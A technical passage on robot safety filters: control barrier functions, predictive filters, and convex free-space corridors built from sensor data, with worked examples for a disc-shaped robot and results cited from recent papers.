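where α is a positive constant. (The general form replaces αh by an increasing function of h.) Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. For a robot that receives a new command every cycle, the corresponding condition is

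h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

with γ between 0 and 1. If h starts out non-negative, it can never become negative. The filter sends the command closest to the policy's that satisfies this inequality.

For the disc, that means choosing two numbers per cycle, one acceleration per axis, compared with 22 in the eleven-step predictive problem. Schoellig and colleagues note that in continuous time, for robots whose commands enter the motion model linearly, the one-step problem is always a quadratic program, even when the rest of the model is nonlinear. A CBF filter can therefore run fast on a small processor.

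The hard part is finding h. The obvious candidate is the clearance, d, in which case the condition limits the speed of approach to αd. With α = 2 per second, the disc may drive at 1 m/s until it is 0.5 m from the wall. From there its speed has to fall in proportion to the clearance, which requires a deceleration of 2 m/s². The disc can manage only 1 m/s², so no admissible command is left, although every earlier command passed the test. With α = 1 per second, the disc can brake hard enough, but it has to start slowing 1 m from the wall.

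A better barrier subtracts the braking distance from the clearance, as *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) does for a wheeled robot near a round obstacle. For the disc facing the wall, this gives h = d − v²/2. With γ = 1, the one-step filter allows exactly what the predictive filter allows and sends the same −0.49 m/s² at 0.55 m, because v²/2 already accounts for the whole braking manoeuvre. A smaller γ spreads the braking out. With γ = 0.2, corrections begin at a clearance of 1 m.

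The problem returns when there are several obstacles. Suppose the disc drives at 1 m/s down the middle of a funnel whose walls each lie at 30 degrees to its path. It approaches each wall at 0.5 m/s, so a barrier for that wall alone reserves 0.125 m for braking. When both clearances reach that value, the disc could avoid either wall on its own by accelerating directly away from it at the limit of 1 m/s². But accelerating directly away from one wall accelerates the disc toward the other. Only backward acceleration helps with both, and avoiding both would take 2 m/s². A collision is now unavoidable, even though each barrier is correct for its own wall. A predictive filter would have braked earlier, because its plan has to stay clear of both walls until the disc stops.

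Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, construct a case in which vehicles with limited acceleration follow a command that the filter accepts, but one control step later can satisfy either of two constraints but not both. Their remedy takes a small step towards prediction by estimating, for each of nine candidate commands, how much room the constraints will jointly leave one step ahead. From 20 starting points in a critical task, the method acted before the ordinary filter ran out of commands that met the constraints, and the vehicles completed the task.

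Retuning a filter after it has run out of admissible commands is less promising. In an example from *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), doubling the constant that plays the role of α in a CBF filter restores admissible commands only briefly. Even maximum braking from the beginning does not keep the robot out of the forbidden region. Its starting position satisfies the geometric constraint, but it is already moving too fast to avoid the region.

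Many implementations apply an emergency command when the one-step problem has no solution. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) states that its safety guarantee does not cover these cases. It suggests taking obstacles into account earlier, flying more slowly or fitting stronger actuators. A predictive filter has a stored plan to use when its own problem has no solution.

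A CBF can derive its barrier from a simulated fallback, so that in theory some admissible command always remains. Kim and colleagues tested this variant, called a backup CBF, in their hallway. It took 10.3 milliseconds per cycle, about eight times as long as shielding, and left the controller's command unchanged only 28.8% of the time. Much of a CBF's computing advantage depends on having a good formula for h beforehand.

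### A slow predictive stage and a fast CBF stage

A predictive filter looks further ahead than a CBF filter but reacts more slowly. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) connects the two in series on walking robots. The robot's laser scanners produce a map of occupied cells, from which the system computes a smooth function h that is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The predictive stage plans a short sequence of velocities that stays close to the desired velocity and satisfies the CBF condition at every step. The CBF stage then corrects the first planned velocity using the current h, with a margin because a walking robot does not follow velocity commands exactly.

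The researchers rolled balls at a four-legged Unitree Go2 and compared each stage alone with the stages combined. They also rolled a yoga ball at a humanoid Unitree G1. The table shows how often the robot avoided the balls.

| Test | Predictive stage alone | CBF stage alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One ball, 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls | 70% | 40% | 90% |
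| Three balls | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The predictive stage tended to sidestep, which took little effort but left small margins, and it failed because it updated too slowly. The CBF stage tended to back away. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute its failures to short-sightedness and to a motion model that leaves out the robot's limits, so a fast ball could require a velocity the robot could not reach. An MPC planner that kept its planned positions out of obstacles but did not use the CBF condition failed all ten trials with the slow ball. If the other results also come from ten trials each, the difference between 90% and 70% is two runs. The gap for the fast single ball is more convincing.

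These results support combining the stages, but the design lacks the guarantee of a Wabersich–Zeilinger filter. Its predictive stage has no terminal safe set. The CBF stage also changes the command after the predictive stage has planned with it, so the robot does not reach x(1), where the shifted plan starts. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead prove safety from the CBF condition and the assumption that the robot tracks its velocity commands closely enough. Their proof does not apply when no reachable velocity satisfies the condition.

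### A miniature racing car with two kinds of driver

Tearle and colleagues tested a predictive safety filter on a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car driving at speed on a track 0.8 m wide. They describe this as the first experimental demonstration of such a filter on a complex and highly dynamic nonlinear system. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Its motion model included the sideways forces on sliding tyres.

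The terminal condition here required the car to be close to steady driving along the centre line, rather than standing still. From the states in this terminal set, a simple steering law keeps the car on the track. The researchers computed the set in advance for 21 curvatures, covering left and right bends. They then searched for states from which the car would leave the set, starting the search from 1,000 random points, and found none.

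In one experiment, a person drove a car with a joystick. At first the driver steered sensibly, and the filter passed on the commands almost unchanged. When the driver then deliberately failed to turn into corners and swerved towards the edge, the filter corrected both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the other experiment, a small neural network learned to imitate an MPC racing controller. The training method, DAgger, lets the network drive, records what the expert controller would have done in the states the network reached, and trains the network again on the enlarged data. This normally means letting a half-trained network make mistakes on the real car, but here the filter kept the car on the track. In the first round, the filter intervened repeatedly because the network's commands cut corners. A few rounds later, there were almost no major interventions, and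 the car's path was close to the expert's.

The same filter worked unchanged for a human and a network, as the theory predicts. Tearle and colleagues demonstrate this with individual drives, but do not report crash rates with and without the filter.

The proof does not fully cover the car either. The terminal set is invariant on stretches of constant curvature, but not strictly where one bend meets the next. The researchers judged this adequate in practice. They also made the track edges and terminal set soft constraints, which the solver may violate for a large penalty, so that it always returns some command. To keep up with 80 cycles a second, the solver improved its previous solution in each cycle without running to full convergence. The car's task was also easier than an indoor robot's in two respects, because a motion-capture system measured its position from outside and the track's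 shape was given to the filter in advance.

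## Building a corridor of free space from sensor data

Tearle and colleagues gave their racing car's safety filter the shape of the track, but a robot in an office has to use a laser scan or depth image to work out where it can drive, and do so again as it moves. A safe corridor represents this free space compactly as overlapping convex regions along one route.

### Why obstacles make planning hard

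A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The floor of an empty rectangular room is convex, but putting a table leg in the middle makes the remaining free floor non-convex, because a line between two spots on opposite sides of the leg can pass through the leg.

This causes trouble for an optimiser. Suppose one safe plan takes the example disc to the left of the table leg and another takes it to the right. The average of the two runs into the leg. Solvers for convex problems rely on moving in a straight line from any permitted solution to a better one. Around a table leg, such a solver may improve the plan only on the side where it started, even if the route on the other side is much shorter. Ten obstacles allow up to 1,024 combinations of left and right, and each may have its own best plan.

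Deits and Tedrake faced this problem when planning footsteps for a humanoid robot. In *Computing Large Convex Regions of Obstacle-Free Space through Semidefinite Programming*, they point out that dividing even a flat floor plan with holes into the fewest possible convex pieces is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large map. A corridor avoids this division because it needs only enough regions to cover one route.

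Representing free space as a convex polygon reduces obstacle avoidance to a few linear inequalities. Each inequality, a·p ≤ b, keeps the robot's centre p on one side of a line. Seven or eight lines can replace hundreds of thousands of scan points.

An L-shaped hallway is not convex, but two rectangles that overlap at the corner can cover it, and the robot can pass from one to the other through the overlap. Choosing the corridor before the optimisation begins also fixes the side on which the robot will pass each obstacle. In *Efficient mixed-integer planning for UAVs in cluttered environments*, Deits and Tedrake leave more of that choice to the optimiser, which selects a free region for each piece of a drone's trajectory. Representing these choices as yes-or-no decisions generally makes the problem slower to solve.

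### From scan points to regions

Building the corridor starts with a set of obstacle points. A laser scanner measures a distance d at each angle θ, which gives a point at (d cos θ, d sin θ) relative to the scanner. The robot's estimated position and heading are then used to place that point on the map. An occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares marked free or occupied, provides one point per occupied square. With 10 cm squares, an obstacle can extend up to 7 cm beyond the centre of its square, so the safety margin must grow by that much.

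The filter also needs a seed path, a rough route for the regions to grow around. Many systems use A* or jump point search, which find a short route of straight segments through the free squares of a grid.

The method in *Planning Dynamically Feasible Trajectories for Quadrotors Using Safe Flight Corridors* (Liu, Watterson and colleagues, 2017) grows one region around each segment. It starts with an ellipse that lies along the segment and contains no obstacle points. The ellipse expands, keeping its proportions, until it touches an obstacle point. The tangent at that point becomes one side of the region, and the method discards all obstacle points on or beyond that line. It then expands the ellipse to the next remaining point and repeats the process until no points are left.

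Wu, Spasojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing a Convex Cover of Collision-Free Space for Trajectory Generation*, give a formula for a starting ellipse of this kind. For a segment of length L, the ellipse reaches L/2 from its centre along the segment and ε across it, where ε is a clearance that the whole path has. An obstacle point at distance s along the segment from the midpoint, and t to the side, touches the ellipse when it has grown by the factor

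√((2s/L)² + (t/ε)²)

The point with the smallest factor sets the first side. A box around the ellipse closes the region where there are no obstacles and limits how many points the method must examine.

Take a seed segment along the x-axis from (0, 0) to (3, 0), with obstacle points at (1.5, 0.8) and (1.5, −0.9), all in metres. The centre of the ellipse is at (1.5, 0), directly between the two points. As the ellipse grows, its top touches the upper point, where the tangent is horizontal. That gives y ≤ 0.8, and the lower point gives y ≥ −0.9. The whole disc has to fit between these lines, so its centre must stay another 0.3 m inside them:

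−0.6 ≤ y ≤ 0.5

The passage is 1.7 m wide, but the centre has only 1.1 m to move in.

The width of the starting ellipse made no difference here because both points lay directly to the side of its centre. It matters a lot for a point near the end of the segment, such as a new obstacle point at (3.4, 0.1). A disc centred on the end of the segment would be safe, since its centre would be 0.41 m from this point. But if ε is 0.1 m, the narrow ellipse touches this point first, and the tangent there runs almost parallel to the path, passing only 0.13 m from the end of the segment. After the 0.3 m shrinkage, the region excludes the seed path beyond about x = 1. If ε is 0.7 m, the tangent is almost perpendicular to the path and 0.41 m beyond the end, so the whole segment stays inside the region.

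*Safe Navigation in Unknown and Cluttered Environments via Direction-Aware Convex Free-Region Generation* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows similar failures in narrow passages, where regions grown from a segment can be too slender to contain the robot's body. One remedy is to enlarge the obstacles by the robot's radius before growing the region, instead of shrinking the region afterwards. If the starting ellipse is clear of the enlarged obstacles, no side of the region can cut into it, so the segment stays inside the region.

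Neighbouring regions must still overlap after shrinking by the disc's radius. Suppose the radius is 0.3 m, one rectangle ends at x = 3 m, and its neighbour begins at x = 2.5 m. The original rectangles overlap by half a metre, but the disc's centre cannot go above x = 2.7 m in the first or below x = 2.8 m in the second, so no permitted route connects them. For regions of any convex shape, a small linear program can check whether a point satisfies both sets of inequalities.

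In *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors*, Wei, Li and Zhang (2026) accept a new corridor only if it is connected, contains the robot's current position and the chosen stretch of path, and stays within the perceived free space. They also warn that a robot can avoid every sampled point and still hit the obstacle. If a scanner samples a flat wall every 0.2 m, a disc of radius 0.3 m can overlap the wall by 17 mm without containing any of the samples. The safety margin has to cover such gaps, and space that the sensors have not seen needs separate treatment.

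### Repeated inflation and rectangles

Deits and Tedrake's IRIS (Iterative Regional Inflation by Semidefinite Programming) starts from a point instead of a segment and cuts a region with tangents in much the same way. It then fits the largest ellipse inside that region, makes new cuts around that ellipse, and repeats until the ellipse almost stops growing. The ellipse's volume never decreases, because each new side is tangent to an enlarged copy of the old ellipse, which therefore still fits inside the new region. The final region is not necessarily the largest available.

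Repetition can make the region much larger. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested IRIS on 387 laser scans averaging about 23,000 points in *Generating Large Convex Polytopes Directly on Point Clouds*. A single pass produced an average volume of 37 m³ in 0.15 seconds. The full method produced 645 m³ but took 1.3 seconds, far too long for a robot that receives a new command every tenth of a second.

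Zhong and colleagues describe the safe flight corridor method as similar to a single pass of IRIS, except that it needs a path to orient the ellipse. Orienting the ellipse this way seems to recover much of the lost space. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,000 trials on each of three kinds of map, limiting IRIS to nearby obstacles to save time.

| Map | IRIS: total volume | IRIS: time | Safe flight corridor: total volume | Safe flight corridor: time |
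|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 108 m³ | 46 ms | 60 m³ | 12 ms |
| Maze | 118 m³ | 34 ms | 84 m³ | 6 ms |
| Real-world scans | 145 m³ | 18 ms | 158 m³ | 3 ms |

The safe flight corridor method was four to six times faster and covered slightly more space on the real-world maps. But it performed poorly at corners in narrow mazes.

The final region IRIS produces may not contain the point it started from, because the ellipse can drift as it grows. In Deits and Tedrake's timing experiments, the starting point stayed inside in 95% of runs. This failure matters more for a safety filter than for choosing footsteps, because a robot whose current position lies outside its region has no permitted plan. Deits and Tedrake suggest stopping the growth as soon as the region no longer includes the starting point. IRIS also requires convex obstacles, but a laser scan meets this requirement if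 each point is treated as a separate obstacle.

Rectangles are simpler because, on a flat grid, four inequalities describe each one and finding it mostly involves looking up grid squares. The usual procedure starts with a small rectangle around a path point and pushes each side outwards in small steps until it meets an obstacle or reaches a maximum distance. *Real-time safe trajectory generation for quadrotor flight in cluttered environments* (Chen, Su and Shen, 2015) builds a drone's corridor from free boxes of various sizes, taken from a three-dimensional grid map.

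Grid-aligned boxes waste space when the walls don't line up with the grid. In a diagonal hallway 1.2 m wide, the largest grid-aligned square measures 0.85 m on each side. Shrinking it by 0.3 m on every side leaves the disc's centre a 0.25 m square to move in. A rectangle turned to match the hallway would, after the same shrinkage, leave a band 0.6 m wide along the whole length. *Teach-Repeat-Replan* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that a corridor of aligned boxes may fail to cover a path through a very narrow opening.

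Qu, Li and Zhong (2025), in *Multi-directional Safe Rectangle Corridor-Based MPC for Nonholonomic Robots Navigation in Cluttered Environments*, try ten orientations at each seed point, nine degrees apart, and keep the largest rectangle. Compared with using aligned rectangles, this reduced the corridor from 52 rectangles to 30 in one simulated environment and raised their average area from 6.9 to 12.8 m². In another, it reduced the number from 17 to 12 and raised the average area from 7.6 to 11.9 m². The abstract reports an average gain in area of 41%, but it calculates the gain as a share of the new area. As a share of the old area, which is the usual measure, the gains are 84% and 57%. Building the whole corridor took 4 milliseconds in the first environment and 2 in the second, about twice as long as with aligned rectangles.

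Whenever the path leaves the current rectangle, the method steps back one path point and grows the next rectangle from there, so that neighbouring rectangles overlap. It later shrinks the rectangles by 0.3 m when it turns them into constraints, so this step alone does not ensure that the robot's centre can cross from one to the next.

### Current speeds

*PathCover* (Narkhede, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) builds regions faster but makes them somewhat smaller. It picks an obstacle point at random and draws a line perpendicular to the direction from the seed to that point, 1% short of the point. It discards every obstacle point beyond the line, then repeats the process with the remaining points until none is left. Geometrically, this is the tangent method with a circle instead of the ellipse and with points taken in random order instead of nearest first.

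To build a corridor, PathCover follows the seed path until the path leaves the current region, then uses the exit point as the next seed. The new region contains a small circle around that point, so the two regions must overlap. Narkhede and colleagues prove that finitely many such regions cover any path clear of obstacles. The proof that the regions are free applies only to the obstacle points supplied.

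They compared PathCover with the published code for safe flight corridors and with FIRI and CIRI, two faster methods derived from IRIS. The table gives averages over 100 simulated three-dimensional environments, each with about 171,000 obstacle points and a path of at least 25 m.

| Method | Time for the corridor | Regions | Linear constraints | Volume per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathCover | 28 ms | 18 | 312 | 155 m³ |
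| CIRI | 460 ms | 51 | 709 | 238 m³ |
| Safe flight corridor | 601 ms | 51 | 698 | 224 m³ |
| FIRI | 1,125 ms | 58 | 1,384 | 367 m³ |

PathCover's regions were the smallest, but it needed the fewest regions. The safe flight corridor code makes one region for every segment of the path, however short, whereas a PathCover region can cover several segments. In a long straight passage, PathCover can need more regions than the safe flight corridor code. With a seed at (0, 0) in the worked example, PathCover's cuts would slant across the passage, and the path would leave the region after about 1.9 m, even without allowing for the robot's radius. The ellipse covered all 3 m at once.

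Fewer constraints also sped up the trajectory optimiser that used the corridor. It averaged 0.18 seconds with PathCover and 1.1 to 1.4 seconds with the other three methods.

A ground robot can usually use a two-dimensional corridor that covers only the next few metres. Narkhede and colleagues ran PathCover on a four-legged Vision60 robot in a narrow indoor passage, growing one region per cycle from laser scans of 26,000 to 150,000 points. Finding the path and building the region took 2.93 milliseconds on average and 7.08 at worst, which leaves most of a 0.1-second control cycle for the optimisation. In two-dimensional simulations, safe flight corridor regions took about twice as long to build as PathCover's and were only 6% to 15% larger.

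Timings from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods. A single pass of IRIS took Zhong and colleagues 146 milliseconds on about 23,000 points. The safe flight corridor code, which does much the same work, averaged 2.7 milliseconds on 10,000 to 50,000 points in Narkhede and colleagues' test. The scenes and computers differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how the methods were programmed.

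### Which path to grow from

The policy's own path is the natural seed for a safety filter's corridor. If ViNT's waypoints pass a chair on the left, the corridor's free regions also lie on the left, and the filter has little to correct. Gao, Wang and colleagues did something similar with human pilots. A person steers a virtual drone through a map, and the system grows a new region whenever the drone leaves the latest one. If the drone has gone back into the previous region, the system deletes the latest one instead, which removes unnecessary loops. The corridor keeps the pilot's route but not the jerky steering. Learned policies choose routes less consistently than pilots do, so a corridor grown from NoMaD's latest path could keep switching from one side of an obstacle to the other.

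A grid planner produces a path that is clear on the map and can lead all the way around a large obstacle. It needs a destination, which can be the policy's last waypoint. However, the shortest route may pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the policy's route, and the filter would then have to override the policy until the robot is past the obstacle. Shortest routes also tend to cut close to corners, where regions grown from segments work poorly. Wu and colleagues address this by adjusting the waypoints and regions together over several rounds. Among scattered obstacles, this nearly halved the final trajectory's objective value, which combines control effort and travel time, compared with the safe flight corridor method, but building the corridor took about twice as long. In mazes, the objective value hardly changed.

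The filter can also reuse its last safe plan as a seed, as long as the plan's path is still free in the current map. Building the corridor to cover this plan, which is also the stored fallback, keeps the fallback inside the regions when they become constraints in MPC. But the plan may extend no further than the robot's braking distance, and a plan that brakes in front of a box doesn't show a way around it.

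The corridor could sensibly follow the policy's path where that path is free of obstacles, use a grid planner to fill any gaps, and still contain the last safe plan. None of these corridor papers tests this combination with a learned policy.

As long as the filter checks the finished corridor, a poor seed can hinder the robot's progress without making it less safe, because the obstacle points determine where the sides go. For example, Song and colleagues' method grows a region around the robot's body and orients the cuts to leave room in the intended direction of travel, taking about 1.5 milliseconds per region in two dimensions. In the two most crowded sets of simulated scenes, the robot always reached its goal. Without this directional preference, it reached the goal in only 80% and 75% of runs, but it still never collided.

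### When the policy's path crosses an obstacle

Suppose the policy's path runs along the x-axis and the front of a wide box is at x = 2. Wei and colleagues use the robot's position as the first seed, step forward along the path, and stop at the first point without enough clearance. With steps of 0.25 m, the last seed for the disc is at x = 1.5, because the next would be only 0.25 m from the box. The region around that seed can extend to x = 1.7 for the robot's centre, so the robot may drive up to the box but not into it. As with braking along the path, the robot deadlocks there unless the policy proposes another route.

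The filter can keep the robot moving by finding the next clear point on the policy's path beyond the box and using a grid planner to connect it to the last clear seed. The corridor then departs from the policy's route only around the obstacle. If the path ends inside the box, the filter needs another destination, such as the nearest free point. But if the last waypoint is inside a thin partition wall, the nearest free point may be in the next room, and the planner would send the robot out through the door to reach it. Limiting the detour's length prevents this.

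Growing a region directly from the blocked part of the path is a mistake because a segment that crosses a wall can pass between two scan points. A narrow ellipse would then produce a sliver of apparently free space through the wall. The shrinkage usually removes such a sliver, since nothing remains of one less than 0.6 m wide. Deits and Tedrake mention that IRIS can sometimes recover from a seed inside an obstacle by reversing one or more sides of the region, but a safety filter needs a method that works every time.

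If no new corridor passes the checks, the filter can keep the old corridor and the plan stored inside it, as long as the latest scan shows that both are still clear.

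## Keeping the predicted motion inside the corridor

To keep the robot inside a corridor, the predictive filter adds the sides of the regions to its optimisation problem as limits on where the planned motion may go.

### From a region to constraints on the plan

If a side has the form a·p ≤ b, where a is a unit vector pointing out of the region, the centre of the example disc must satisfy a·p ≤ b − 0.3. In the passage between the two obstacle points, this gave −0.6 ≤ y ≤ 0.5.

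Let the matrix Aⱼ and the vector bⱼ hold all the sides of region j after this shrinkage. The corridor-constrained filter chooses the commands u(0), …, u(N−1) that

minimise |u(0) − proposed command|²

subject to

- x(0) = the measured state
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) at every step
- u(i) and v(i) within the limits on acceleration and speed
- Aⱼ p(i) ≤ bⱼ for i = 1, …, N, where j is the region for step i
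- v(N) = 0

The last line requires the plan to end in the terminal safe set, where the robot is at rest in free space. With eight sides per region and eleven steps, the corridor adds 88 inequalities.

Since the disc's motion model is linear, this is a quadratic program. Every predicted position is a weighted sum of the commands plus a part fixed by the current state. Two cycles ahead, for example,

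p(2) = p(0) + 0.2 v(0) + 0.015 u(0) + 0.005 u(1)

Substituting this into a·p ≤ b gives a linear inequality in u(0) and u(1). A speed limit of 1 m/s in every direction bounds the velocity by a circle, so we replace the circle with an inscribed octagon to keep the constraints linear. This lowers the top speed by at most 8%.

Wheeled robots that cannot slide sideways make the problem nonlinear. Qu and colleagues describe theirs by a forward speed s and a heading ψ:

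rate of change of x = s cos ψ

rate of change of y = s sin ψ

The sides of the region are still straight, but the predicted position now depends on the sines and cosines of the planned headings. Suppose a wide region ends at x = 0.6 m. Turning 60 degrees left or right and then driving 1 m takes the robot to x = 0.5 m. The average of those two plans is to drive 1 m straight ahead, which ends at x = 1 m, outside the region. The permitted commands therefore no longer form a convex set.

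Qu and colleagues use IPOPT, a general solver for nonlinear problems. A common alternative, sequential quadratic programming, approximates the problem with a quadratic program around the current plan, solves that, and repeats. The resulting plan can violate the true constraints slightly, so a filter should run the commands through the full motion model before storing them as a fallback.

### The disc drifting towards a side

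Suppose the disc is in the passage at y = 0.3 m, driving forwards and drifting towards the upper side. The limit is y ≤ 0.5, so 0.2 m remains. The policy's proposed action would keep the current velocity. The disc can accelerate independently along each axis and has plenty of room ahead, so only the sideways motion matters.

At a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s, the disc drifts 0.04 m during the current cycle. Full sideways braking then takes another 0.4²/2 = 0.08 m:

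0.3 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.42 ≤ 0.5

The filter accepts the command. At 0.6 m/s the same sum gives

0.3 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.54 > 0.5

One cycle of coasting would bring the disc only to y = 0.36, well inside the region, but after that no amount of braking could keep it there. The filter has to start braking now. Let b be the sideways deceleration during this cycle. The disc then has to satisfy

0.3 + (0.06 − 0.005b) + (0.6 − 0.1b)²/2 ≤ 0.5

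Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

b² − 13b + 8 ≤ 0

The smallest b that satisfies this is (13 − √137)/2, or about 0.65 m/s². (It is 0.67 if the disc has to hold each command for a full cycle.)

The filter removes only the motion towards the side of the corridor and does not change the forward part of the command. Over the next few cycles it stops the drift completely, and the disc ends up driving along the line y = 0.5, whereas a wall straight ahead would have stopped it.

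The filter accepts coasting up to a sideways speed of 0.54 m/s. Above 0.63 m/s, the disc would cross the limit even with immediate full braking, so the problem would have no solution. The filter never lets the disc reach such a state in an unchanged corridor. But if a new scan moves the side inwards while the disc is drifting, the problem can become unsolvable from one cycle to the next.

### Assigning steps to regions

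The passage consists of a single region, so every step has the same limits. In a longer corridor, the filter must assign each predicted position to a region. With a poor assignment, it may fail to find a plan even though the route is clear.

Suppose region A allows the disc's centre up to x = 1.8 m, and region B begins at x = 1.5 m. The disc is at x = 1.0 m, driving towards B at its top speed of 1 m/s. If the filter assigns the first three steps to A and the rest to B, the disc has to reach x = 1.5 m by the fourth step. It can only reach 1.4 m by then, so the problem has no solution. Switching too late also fails. If the disc is at x = 1.4 m and the filter assigns all eleven steps to A, the disc has to stop within 0.4 m, but it needs 0.5 m.

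**Sequential assignment.** Qu and colleagues apply only the current rectangle to the whole horizon and switch when the robot moves into the next one. This keeps the problem small, with four inequalities per step. But if the filter's plans must end at rest, the disc has to be able to stop inside A until it reaches B. The overlap is 0.3 m long, so the disc can enter it at no more than √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77 m/s. It would slow down at every short overlap, even in an empty hallway.

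The filter should also wait to switch regions until the rest of its stored plan fits inside the new one. Suppose the next region is a side hallway 1 m wide, which leaves a strip 0.4 m wide for the disc's centre. If the filter switches as soon as the centre enters that strip at 1 m/s, the disc again has to stop within 0.4 m, which it cannot do.

*Corridor-based Adaptive Control Barrier & Lyapunov Functions for Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (Mohammad and Bezzo, 2025) defines the corridor as a continuous strip, bounded by one curve on each side of the planned path. One reason Mohammad and Bezzo give for not using convex regions is that a robot confined to a chain of polygons may fail to advance where two of them barely overlap.

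With **fixed assignment**, the filter chooses the switching times before it optimises. *Fast Trajectory Planning for Multiple Quadrotors using Relative Safe Flight Corridor* (2019) takes them from an initial trajectory, switching halfway through the trajectory's time in each overlap. The paper also warns against switching the constraints for walls and those for other robots at the same instant, because this can leave no solution.

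In *Real-Time Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization with Time-Triggered Corridor Constraints*, Yu, Nagpal and colleagues (2022) prove that fixing the switching times does not make the trajectory worse if they match those of the best trajectory. Finding those times exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Yu and colleagues approximate them by bisection between a set of times that works and one that is too short, using a solver that detects when a problem has no solution. In their simulations, this was 50 to 200 times faster than mixed-integer programming, and the objective being minimized rose by less than 10%. They also used the method to fly a drone through hoops indoors.

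A filter already has a safe plan, which gives it a better source of switching times than a planner has. In *Online Distributed Trajectory Planning for Quadrotor Swarm with Feasibility Guarantee* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021), each part of the new plan except the last keeps the region that the old plan used for the same moment. The last part gets a new region, which the planner grows around the old plan's end point. The old plan, extended by waiting at its end point, therefore satisfies every new constraint, so the problem always has a solution and needs no soft constraints. Planning for 60 simulated drones took an average of 15.5 milliseconds per drone. The proof assumes that the free space is known in advance and that each drone follows its trajectory accurately.

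Taking the times from the policy's path can fail where this method works. Suppose the disc is at rest at x = 1.0 and the policy's path leads into B. The disc can move only 0.3 m in eleven steps if it must start and end at rest. Assigning the last step to B therefore makes the problem infeasible, even though the disc could safely stay in A.

**Mixed-integer assignment.** The optimiser can also choose the regions itself. It gets a variable z for every pair of a step and a region, which must be either 0 or 1. Each side of the region becomes

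a·p(i) ≤ b + M(1 − z)

where M is a very large number. If z is 1, the side applies as usual. If z is 0, the limit is so loose that it has no effect. A further constraint requires at least one z to be 1 at every step.

With three regions and eleven steps, there are 33 of these variables and 177,147 ways to assign one region to each step. The worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (Pries, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with an iterative method that alternates between smoothing the trajectory and solving a shortest-path problem to find the best sequence of regions for it. The work per iteration grows only linearly with the number of regions. But the method finds a local optimum, and there is no general guarantee that it finds any trajectory when speed and acceleration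 are limited. Its intermediate trajectories may also violate constraints, so a filter could not use one if time ran out.

Integer variables can also make a planner less reliable. In the benchmark in *Geometrically Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Multicopters* (2021), methods that used integer variables to allocate time to regions had relatively low success rates. Methods that could not adjust the timing produced trajectories with relatively large control effort.

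The problem is easier for a filter than for these planners, which optimise whole flights, because a filter looks only about a second ahead and the regions come in a known order. If the robot never goes back to an earlier region, only 78 of the 177,147 assignments remain, or 12 if there are two regions. A filter could solve the quadratic programs for all 12 in parallel and apply the smallest correction. The inherited assignment is one of the 12, so at least one program is guaranteed to have a solution.

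### Between one predicted position and the next

A filter that checks positions only at the end of each cycle can miss a slight collision between checks. Convex regions mostly prevent this, because if two successive positions lie in the same region, so does the straight line between them. Over one cycle, the disc's actual path curves away from that line by at most 0.1²/8 m, or 1.25 mm, along each axis, so an extra margin of 2 mm is enough.

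A larger gap can open when the filter switches regions. At the inside corner of an L-shaped hallway, one position may lie only in the first rectangle and the next only in the second, so the line between them cuts the corner. With positions 0.1 m apart, the disc's centre can stray up to 5 cm outside both rectangles. The disc still misses the wall because shrinking both rectangles by 0.3 m leaves about 12 cm of clearance on the diagonal. A robot of the same size driving at 3 m/s could cut the corner by 15 cm and hit the wall. To prevent this, the filter can require the position at each switch to lie in both regions, so that every line between successive positions stays inside one of them.

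Curves with control points need no separate margin. A Bézier curve is a smooth curve defined by a few control points, and it stays inside any convex region that contains them all. Park and colleagues build drone trajectories from such curves, as do Pries and colleagues. Pries and colleagues also limit speed and acceleration this way, since the derivatives of a Bézier curve are also Bézier curves.

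The disc's path over one cycle is a Bézier curve with control points p, p + 0.05v and p′, where p′ is the next position. Suppose the disc is at the limit y = 0.5, drifting outwards at 0.05 m/s, and brakes the drift at 1 m/s². It is back at y = 0.5 at the end of the cycle, so both sampled positions pass, even though it was 1.25 mm over the limit halfway through. The middle control point lies at y = 0.5025 and fails the check. Requiring this one extra point per step to lie within the region's sides keeps the whole path inside the region, and the problem is still a quadratic program. The check is slightly too strict, since the control point can lie outside the region when the curve does not.

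### Robots that are not round

A disc needs the same room at every heading, but most robots don't. Take a cart 0.8 m long and 0.4 m wide. The smallest circle around it has a diameter of 0.89 m, so a filter that treats the cart as a disc would never let it through a gap of 0.8 m. In fact the cart fits easily if it faces the right way. When its heading differs from the direction of the gap by an angle θ, it takes up a width of

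0.8 sin θ + 0.4 cos θ

This stays below 0.8 m for angles up to about 37 degrees.

In a convex region the filter only has to check the cart's corners, because the whole cart lies inside if all four corners do. If c is the position of a corner relative to the centre and R(θ) turns it by the heading, each side of the region gives

a·(p + R(θ)c) ≤ b

for each corner. R(θ) contains sines and cosines, so these constraints are nonlinear even for a robot that can move in any direction. A filter can make them linear by taking the headings from its previous plan. It then cannot discover that turning would let the robot through.

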